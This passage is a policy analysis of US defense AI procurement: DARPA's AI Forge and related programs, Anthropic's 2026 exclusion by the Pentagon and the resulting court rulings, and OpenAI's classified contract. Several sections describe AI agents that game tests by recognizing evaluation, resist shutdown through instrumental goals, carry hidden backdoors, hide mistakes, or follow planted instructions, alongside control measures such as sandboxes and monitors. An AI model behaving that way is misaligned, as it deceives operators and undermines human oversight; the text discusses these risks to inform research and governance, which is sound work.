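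SABER studies how reliably AI systems perform on missions, and the frontier developers do not make most of those systems. DARPA did not design it to study models that deceive their own side. Its effect on reliability is also uncertain, because DARPA named the Pentagon's operational test office as one of the intended users in March 2025, and Hegseth cut that office by about half two months later.

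Two newer DARPA efforts come closer to studying loss of control. One of them, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence* (2026), asks for groups of AI agents that can carry on a mission without a central commander. The groups must survive failures that include agents "going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission." An instrumental goal is a means to another goal. For example, an agent might avoid being shut down so that it can finish its task. All work will take place in simulation. But the program's main purpose is to make groups of autonomous agents more capable, which partly depends on controlling rogue members.

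The other is a solicitation for a testbed based on auctions and markets, in which DARPA wants AI systems to be free to use strategies such as deception and collaboration. The testbed may use only a system's inputs and outputs. It could show that a model deceives others in a simulated market, but probably not why.

### AI Forge and models that deceive

DARPA's AI Forge program addresses deceptive models directly. The agency runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies met to agree on what research the program should support. DARPA published the resulting list of 15 problems in June without naming the companies.

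Several of them would fit on an alignment researcher's own list:

- secure "sandboxes" that limit what an agent can do, on the assumption that its goals may differ from its operator's
- tests that an agent cannot game by recognizing that it is in a test, including searches for deception and "goal drift"
- ways to trace how an agent formed its goals and plans
- tools that can correct or pause an agent while it works, for example by taking away its access to other software

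This research is relevant to catastrophic risk. DARPA addresses deception more explicitly than resistance to correction. It asks how operators can intervene quickly, with incomplete information and without disrupting the mission, but gives less attention to an agent that tries to prevent the intervention. The sandboxes may help with such an agent, since they are meant to hold even if the agent is untrustworthy.

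DARPA wants models to notice when they are uncertain and stop to ask a human when the stakes are high. This also differs from the obedience that a military customer might want. An agent that did this well would sometimes delay carrying out an order, and it might score worse on a simple refusal test as a result.

Military needs also shape the research agenda in a less reassuring way. One problem on the agenda is how to secure models that keep learning after deployment. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to solve the security problems that the learning creates. A model that changes in the field can drift away from the version that testers approved. Research on securing these models could reduce that danger, but it could also make the military more willing to deploy them.

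The plans for the next round are even closer to concerns about losing control of AI. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the program's website, lists nine problems, including how to control AI systems that do research and development on their own.

AI Forge has an agenda and applicants but no findings so far. After the first call for proposals, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million for 12 months of work, including overhead but not computing. That would pay for a professor, several junior researchers and their travel.

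### Who does the research and who sells the product

AI Forge pays universities. According to GovSignals, only US universities and military academies may apply, although they can bring in industry partners with approval. AI developers mostly advise and supply resources. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, the program's manager, Marge (2026), wrote that the companies help select projects and provide computing and credits for their models. In return, they can get intellectual property, early versions of software, potential recruits and help with security clearances. DARPA also tells them that the program is a way to "expand national security credibility," which seems more useful to their sales departments than to their safety teams.

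This arrangement could still help those teams. A university group might invent a better test for deception, and because projects should publish under permissive open-source licenses, every developer could use it. The work does not need a secret network, and the results would reach public models as well as military ones.

Its main technical weakness may be limited access to models. Credits let researchers send prompts to a frontier model, but DARPA has not said that the companies will share model weights. Interpretability teams may therefore have to work on weaker open models and hope the results apply to frontier models.

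The CDAO, which signed the 2025 prototype agreements, is also one of AI Forge's government sponsors. It therefore helps sponsor control research at universities while buying agents from developers under separate terms, and no public information links the research to the purchases. A developer could satisfy its prototype agreement without using any of AI Forge's results.

There are good reasons to fund safety research separately from the purchase of AI tools. Research often fails, and a commander who needs a tool by spring cannot wait for a theory of how models deceive. A university also has no product to protect, so it can publish an embarrassing result about a model more freely than the company that sells it. The drawback is that the research money does not go to the people who know the newest models best.

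AI Forge is the closest match to the public investment that Rosenblatt and Berg called for in December 2025, and DARPA justifies it with the same argument about commercial neglect. The program is evidence that a defense agency can want control research and be willing to fund it. But it follows a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and its rules do not require developers to do such research themselves. DARPA hopes that early results will persuade them to invest. The first good evidence of an effect on developers would be one of them adopting a method from the program or assigning its own researchers to one of the program's problems.

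### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

The Pentagon could apply this research to what it buys, for instance by requiring every AI agent to pass a test for deception before it gets access to a weapons network. The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in the defense authorization act for 2026, is the most obvious body to do this.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, as reproduced in AGORA, gave the defense secretary until April 1, 2026 to establish the committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead it, and its members would include the second-ranking officers of the military services (DefenseScoop, 2025), all of whom can change what the department buys.

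Congress asked the committee to forecast the development of AI, assess what adversaries are doing, study the threats and write policies to reduce the risks. Lawfare notes that its remit includes artificial general intelligence, which the act does not define. In a legal analysis, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count the committee among the act's most notable AI provisions because it puts senior officials in charge of policy on evaluating and governing such systems. The committee's job is to make policy, so any research would have to come from elsewhere.

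Members of Congress have continued to raise the subject, for different reasons. A month before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). A committee concerned mainly with that competition might recommend buying AI faster. In June, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study the national security implications of AGI.

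As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record that the steering committee has met, issued a report or adopted a policy. It may be working in secret, as its members do on many subjects. But only the developers' cleared staff could see a secret policy, so most of the people who study deception and control at these companies would not know what the Pentagon wanted from them.

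## Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept any lawful use of their AI models. Anthropic refused, and within two months the department had excluded it. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the government had to file emails and memos that would normally have stayed private. Because of those filings, this is the best-documented case of a defense customer pressuring an AI developer.

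### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified portal. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

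Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft contract language from early December. On January 9, while they were still negotiating, Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. The order, which appears in a part of the AI strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," meant that an exception for Anthropic would have broken the secretary's own rule.

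Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the term by 5 p.m. on February 27. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

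President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, his statement would have forced cloud companies with military contracts to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order such a ban.

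Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They never signed it. Within days, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Anthropic's case for the two limits

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet good enough to operate weapons without human supervision. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit later described the kind of use at issue, in which Claude could identify an object as a military target, decide that it met the conditions for an attack, and launch the weapon. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not do this reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A language model can depart from what its developers intended or repeat errors in its training data, and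 without human supervision nobody may notice in time.

This is a claim about mission reliability, so it should lapse if models improve enough.

The argument about surveillance was partly legal. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, in ways lawmakers had not foreseen. For example, an agency that may lawfully look up one person's public records could use a model to assemble profiles of millions of people. "All lawful purposes" would permit anything that Congress had not yet restricted. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a problem of control as well as privacy.

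Finally, Anthropic argued that the department did not have to buy from it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

Anthropic's reasons were not all technical, which weakens this case. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." If reliability had been the only problem, Anthropic could have handed over its evidence and left the decision to the department. Michael could fairly suspect that better test results would not have ended the disagreement, at least over surveillance.

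### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

For the Pentagon, the main issue was who decides how the military fights. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company," as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president and Congress can tighten the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither has any say over a company's usage policy. On this view, if the law is too permissive, Congress should change it, and a supplier should not write its own restrictions into a contract instead.

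Another objection was practical. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Suppose a ship's crew is using Claude to track dozens of incoming aircraft, and the commander wants the system to fire without waiting for approval of each shot. Someone would have to decide within seconds whether this is "lethal autonomous warfare," and a phone call to Anthropic could take too long.

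Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But the D.C. Circuit took the worry seriously. It noted that a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an operation abroad had left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

In a memo on March 2, Michael wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party," perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors. A buyer of ordinary software can have its engineers read the code, so it doesn't need to trust the seller much. A buyer of a neural network has to rely more on trust in the developer and has little to replace that trust if it is lost.

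Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution, and Amodei has described the result as an "identity, character, values, and personality." An officer could therefore reasonably wonder how Claude would behave in an operation that Anthropic disliked.

This is close to what safety researchers say about sleeper agents, and it is correct, but it applies to every supplier. According to Judge Lin's order, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The department replaced one model it could not inspect with others it could not inspect, which did not help it find hidden behavior. Its distrust of Anthropic also came from an open disagreement, whereas a company that planned to sabotage a military system would have more reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

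The department said it couldn't solve the problem by simply no longer buying Claude, because contractors build Claude into their own products and the model would have remained in those systems after Anthropic's direct contract was canceled. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates a problem when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of that technology, because commanders then cannot be sure what capabilities they have.

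The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act is hard to reconcile with its distrust of Anthropic. A supplier can be both essential and risky, and heavy dependence on Claude would make a veto by the company more dangerous. But the Pentagon was threatening to force Anthropic to keep supplying a model that the Pentagon could not inspect.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The laws define a supply-chain risk in similar terms, but much of the outcome depended on the differences.

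| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
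| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the department by 2–1, September 25 |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stays |

Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's entire rationale was contained in Michael's four-page memo. Michael wrote it one business day after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. The department's rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did this one. The law also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had.

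The department's technical argument changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Lin answered that the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The department had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes and did not tell the court that it had found any.

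Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had accused it of "a master class in arrogance." The government's later behavior also did not suggest that it feared sabotage by the company. In April, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

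The two Trump appointees on the appeals panel had signaled their view at a hearing in May. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September opinion, worried that the model was still unpredictable.

Katsas and Rao read the 2018 law broadly. According to the trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. Under these definitions, neither word requires a bad motive, and Anthropic arranges its product in a way that denies a function when it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The judges held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does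 it," though they accepted that the company had noble intentions.

They also answered the point that Anthropic has no kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their reply that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The judges thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. They excused the lack of advance notice because the department sent its materials to Anthropic on March 19, considered the company's response, and refused on June 3 to reverse its decision.

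The two courts disagreed most sharply about motive, drawing opposite conclusions from the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the appeals judges observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept giving it work. They saw Anthropic's refusal of the contract term as the cause, since the punishment came only after that refusal. Lin observed that the department had been content with Anthropic's two limits for the two years they had been in force. Because the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, Lin saw the speech as the cause.

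Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the final refusal and the public criticism, which is a problem for both inferences. What officials wrote at the time is better evidence. Hegseth's post supports both readings, since he denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and repeated the demand for full access. Michael's memo favors Lin's reading, because it lists press coverage as a reason the risk increased, and a company's press coverage has no bearing on whether its model will work.

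Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the appeals case. She reasoned that because "manipulate" appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," it should cover only similar conduct, namely subversive acts carried out by deception. She did not think Congress meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." Because she found that the law did not authorize the exclusion, she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim.

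Henderson's reading is more natural for a law about supply-chain attacks. If "manipulate" covers any skillful arrangement of a product, the other verbs in the list add very little. The majority's reading better fits the fact that an AI developer can use training to limit what a customer can do, openly and without sabotage, though Congress was probably not thinking of that in 2018.

The two decisions are legally compatible. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny.

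### Appeals and the move off Claude

The September ruling changed little in practice, because the exclusion it upheld was already in force. On April 8, the appeals court had refused to pause the exclusion during the case. The judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

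Lin had meanwhile suspended Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the other designation on March 26, and ruled permanently against all three in August. As a result, civilian agencies may use Claude, and defense contractors may use it in work unrelated to the military. But Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon directly or through a contractor.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive decisions in three major cases since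 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The Pentagon continued replacing Claude while the litigation was pending. Its 180-day deadline for removing Claude fell in early September, and that month Michael said the transition of classified work was about 90% complete, with the rest due by October. By then, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to supply models for classified networks. Even if Anthropic wins its appeal, the department could keep using Anthropic's rivals, since both Lin and Anthropic accept that the department may choose its own suppliers.

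The loss of classified work probably cost Anthropic's safety researchers little directly, since so little information from it had ever reached them.

### The money at risk

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

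These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had a strong incentive to make them large. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction had by then suspended most of the penalties. The exclusion that survives is much narrower than the one Anthropic based its estimates on, so the actual loss should be smaller.

The threatened penalty was much larger than the reward for cooperating. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, it is at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement and about a thousand times what the department had committed when it signed. A contract of that size could not plausibly affect Anthropic's research, but a threat to most of its business with government suppliers, and perhaps to its cloud providers, could.

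The court record shows no sign that Anthropic cut safety research in response. A company that fears losing billions might protect its products first, because they fund everything else. Anthropic might instead protect safety research, since its reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and attract customers. The lawsuits suggest that Anthropic thought its limits on how customers use Claude were worth a large expense, but they do not show how many people study deception or control.

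The clearest interruption of safety-related work may have been at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear weapons questions. After Trump's order, the agency issued "stop-work" orders to Anthropic and, according to Judge Lin's order, told its teams to pause work it funded that used the company's models. Lin's order does not identify the projects, so it's unclear whether any concerned weapons safeguards. Lin's injunction came about three weeks later, and Anthropic was working with the Energy Department again by October. The interruption may have been short, but it shows that a dispute over a defense contract can disrupt work on catastrophic risk at an agency that had no part in the dispute.

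### The signal to other suppliers

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters were as varied as retired military leaders, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations. In California, trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Anthropic's work. They feared that the government could do to them what it had done to Anthropic, without any findings or process.

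Henderson thought the majority had made this worse. Whoever replaced Anthropic, she wrote, would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat." CCIA, which represents technology companies and backed Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint, that the government now uses a law against foreign espionage to press its suppliers in negotiations.

Companies could draw from this the mild lesson that they should settle their terms before the military depends on their technology and keep disagreements out of the press. That would leave the public less informed, but it would not have to affect research.

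The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could reach further, because it concerns how developers train their models. In describing the risk, the court pointed out that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The restrictions the court described include those that keep Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. If training a product to decline something counts as "manipulating" it, then training a model to refuse help with such weapons, the most widely accepted safeguard in the industry, meets that part of the definition.

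The Pentagon would have little reason to blacklist a company for refusing to help with nerve gas. The secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, and the majority tied this one to a contract dispute. It is more likely that a developer's lawyers will ask whether each refusal trained into a government model could count against the company, and the easiest response would be to remove it. Removing refusals would make the model more obedient. It would affect research on catastrophic risk only if the staff who do that research also had to remove the refusals, or if the developer stopped studying a safeguard that its government customers disliked.

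The Pentagon's black-box argument could also have led it to require evidence about hidden behavior from all its suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, and to pay for tools for examining a model's internal workings. DARPA funds some work of this kind at universities. Nothing in either court's account suggests that the argument led the department to ask Anthropic's replacements for such evidence.

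### Whether researchers now speak less freely

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief in the California case warning that the penalties would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand AI and its potential for "catastrophic misuse." Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. Their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so the signers were not arguing for their companies' commercial interests.

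Their worry has a specific basis in the Pentagon's memo, in which Michael cited public statements by Amodei "and others associated with the company" as grounds for distrust. Safety researchers regularly publish evidence that their companies' models deceive users, evade monitoring or behave differently in tests. If the government can treat a company's public remarks as a sign of hostility, an executive might ask a researcher to delay an awkward paper until after a contract negotiation. Outsiders would then lose information about models that the military may be using.

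The briefs predict this effect but do not document it. Employees in the D.C. Circuit case filed their first version in March, within two weeks of the designation, which was too early to measure any change in what researchers publish. The large number of signatories is weak evidence that employees still felt able to speak, since those who did not would not have signed. Better evidence of the effect would be a withdrawn paper, a new rule on publication, or a researcher's account of a manager who cited the Pentagon.

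Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, so the government may not punish a company for a paper or an essay. But under the D.C. Circuit's decision, it may exclude a company that acts on the same views by refusing a contract term. A developer whose researchers find a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons therefore takes a large risk by writing that finding into a contract, even though the researchers can safely publish it.

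### The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. This policy covers the safeguards that Anthropic's models need against catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and is separate from the usage policy that the Pentagon objected to. If the Pentagon's pressure caused the rewrite, this would be the clearest case so far of a defense customer changing a developer's rules on catastrophic risk.

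The court record gives little support to the idea that Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy to show the Pentagon goodwill while holding firm elsewhere. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In Lin's detailed account of the emails, the February 24 meeting and Michael's memo, nobody asks for a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy or gives Anthropic credit for one. It would be strange for a company to risk billions of dollars by refusing what its customer wanted, then give up something the customer had not requested.

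The ultimatum is a poor explanation for Anthropic's rewrite of its main safety policy. A company afraid of losing revenue might decide to drop rules that could slow its next model, but Lin found that Hegseth first raised the supply-chain designation on February 24, which left four days in the month. Anthropic is unlikely to have started and finished the rewrite in that time.

The longer dispute is harder to rule out as a cause. Anthropic had known since the fall that the department wanted fewer restrictions, and since January 9 that Hegseth had made this a general rule. But competitors were also releasing models quickly, which would have pushed Anthropic in the same direction even if it had never sold anything to the military. The events happened in the same month, so their timing cannot separate these causes. Dated drafts of the policy, or an account from the people who wrote it, could help.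 If the main changes were already in a draft from before the GenAI.mil talks, the dispute did not cause them.

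## The classified agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI agreed on February 27, 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, a few hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's. The talks had begun only two days earlier, according to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes," which Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third. It also promised that safety researchers with security clearances would take part in the deployment, which is the most direct public link between a defense contract and a developer's safety staff.

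The three limits in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rule out mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens on their behavior.

### What the published clauses require

OpenAI has published a few sentences of the contract itself.

| Subject | Key words | What the Pentagon has to do |
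|---|---|---|
| General use | "all lawful purposes" | Stay within the law and its established safety and oversight procedures |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Keep a human in control wherever a rule already demands it |
| High-stakes decisions | None that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Leave to people the decisions that existing rules reserve for them |
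| Testing of weapons | "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" | Test autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in realistic conditions first, as its 2023 directive says |
| Private information | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans | Follow existing surveillance law and have a defined foreign intelligence purpose |
| Police work at home | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit | Obey the existing limits on using the military for law enforcement |

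Most of these clauses repeat duties the Pentagon already had. Repeating them has some value, because OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms. But the clauses are narrower than the limits OpenAI announced. No law bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

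A commander might send a drone into an area with orders to attack any radar it finds. The department could decide that the commander exercised enough judgment at launch, and the clause would then not require anyone to approve each strike. OpenAI's public promise would still seem to forbid its model from directing that drone.

Only the testing clause covers how well a system works, and it concerns mission reliability. It also depends on the Pentagon's capacity to test, which Hegseth had reduced nine months earlier by cutting the operational test office.

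### Cloud servers and the safety stack

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. The Pentagon may use them only through cloud servers, not on "edge" devices such as computers inside aircraft or drones. OpenAI argues that its models therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need to carry the model on board.

Limiting the models to the cloud makes some weapons harder to build, since a drone that loses its connection can no longer use the model, but it doesn't rule out all of them. A model on a distant server could pick a target and send the coordinates by radio. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) says that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems, though they are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. thezvi writes that Anthropic thought the condition made no difference,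 because any such use of its models would run in the cloud anyway.

OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards around the model. It says it will not supply models without safety training, and will run and update its own classifiers to check that the military respects the limits. At a meeting on the day of the deal, Sam Altman told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Goldman (2026) reports this in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, citing a person at the meeting and a written summary.

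These would be the most useful terms for safety, but none of them appears in the clauses OpenAI published. They may be in a section headed "System Oversight," but Biddle found that its entire text was blacked out in the released version of the February 27 amendment. Without that text, it's impossible to tell whether the Pentagon has to accept OpenAI's safeguards or has only tolerated them so far.

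The difference would matter if OpenAI and the department disagreed. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the department both cared so much about "all lawful use" in their talks because they believed a supplier that accepted it could not deliberately build a model to refuse lawful requests. If that's right, OpenAI can't build its models to refuse them either. thezvi concludes that the deal depends mainly on trust, because OpenAI is relying on the department to respect refusals that the contract may not protect.

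OpenAI claimed its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's, saying other developers had weakened their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. thezvi disputed this in March, writing that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The California court's August findings about Claude Gov's limited monitor were closer to OpenAI's account.

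OpenAI's arrangement would therefore be an improvement if it works as described. But even with private sources, thezvi seems to have overestimated what a developer could see on a classified network, and no court has examined OpenAI's account of its own access.

### The March additions on surveillance

The first version of the contract drew criticism within days, mostly over data the government buys. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy personal information from data brokers, and that using AI to analyze enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. The original clause covered only "private information," which might not include location records or browsing histories that anyone can buy.

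Altman asked Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop*. On March 2, OpenAI published two new sentences of the contract. Under the first, the military may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including with data bought from brokers. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

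Altman told employees that rushing out the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy." A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place."

The additions go further than the law does, since the law lets agencies analyze purchased data about Americans. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought them an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Carson then showed how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer could get around them:

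1. The contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines "surveillance" as intercepting communications. Analyzing records that the government has already bought would not count.
2. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time. A single query about which phones were near a certain street in Tulsa on a certain day might be neither.
3. The sentence says that "the Department understands" the limit in a certain way, which may be weaker than simply prohibiting the conduct.

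The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users whose location data US Special Operations Command bought. If 1% of those users were American, the military would have had data on nearly a million Americans without intending to track any of them. Laperruque also asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a query for it.

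These arguments concern lawful use and civil liberties and have little direct bearing on catastrophic risk, but they affect what OpenAI's safety staff would have to do. A classifier that enforces the March language has to distinguish an analyst studying a foreign network from one profiling Americans, and the two may submit very similar files. Someone has to build and check that classifier, which would not help detect a deceptive model.

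### What researchers "in the loop" could do

OpenAI's promise about safety staff is brief. The company says that engineers with clearances will help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop," and elsewhere on the same page that these researchers will "help improve systems over time."

A researcher "in the loop" might read samples of the model's reasoning on the classified network every day, or might answer a call from an engineer twice a year. OpenAI does not say whether the researchers can see prompts and answers, can block an update, or work on this full time.

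With real access, researchers could learn things that are hard to learn elsewhere. OpenAI has found in its own tests that agents behave differently in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and researchers could look for the same gap in military work on a classified network. They could check whether an agent that claims to have read 400 intercepted messages actually opened them all. They could also see how agents respond to instructions planted in documents by foreign intelligence services, which are more skilled and patient than the opponents most commercial customers face.

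The researchers might also be able to act on what they found by adjusting the classifiers or suggesting changes to the training of the next version. Altman told staff that OpenAI would decide which models it deployed and where, so evidence that a model hid its mistakes could lead the company to withhold it. Anthropic had much less opportunity to act on such findings about Claude.

Secrecy would limit how far any discovery could spread. Government employees and contractors with clearances generally have to submit writing about classified work for review, and a paper could not include the prompts, the answers or the details of a mission. Even an agent's failure rate might be secret, since an enemy could use it. Staff with clearances also could not show the evidence to colleagues without them.

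A general lesson from classified work could still become public. If researchers found that an agent skips documents when a task runs past a certain length, they could recreate the problem with public court filings and publish that experiment. The Energy Department's nuclear agency similarly wrote Anthropic a list of warning signs that omitted the underlying secrets. The Pentagon could describe failures in the same way, but OpenAI has not announced a procedure for this.

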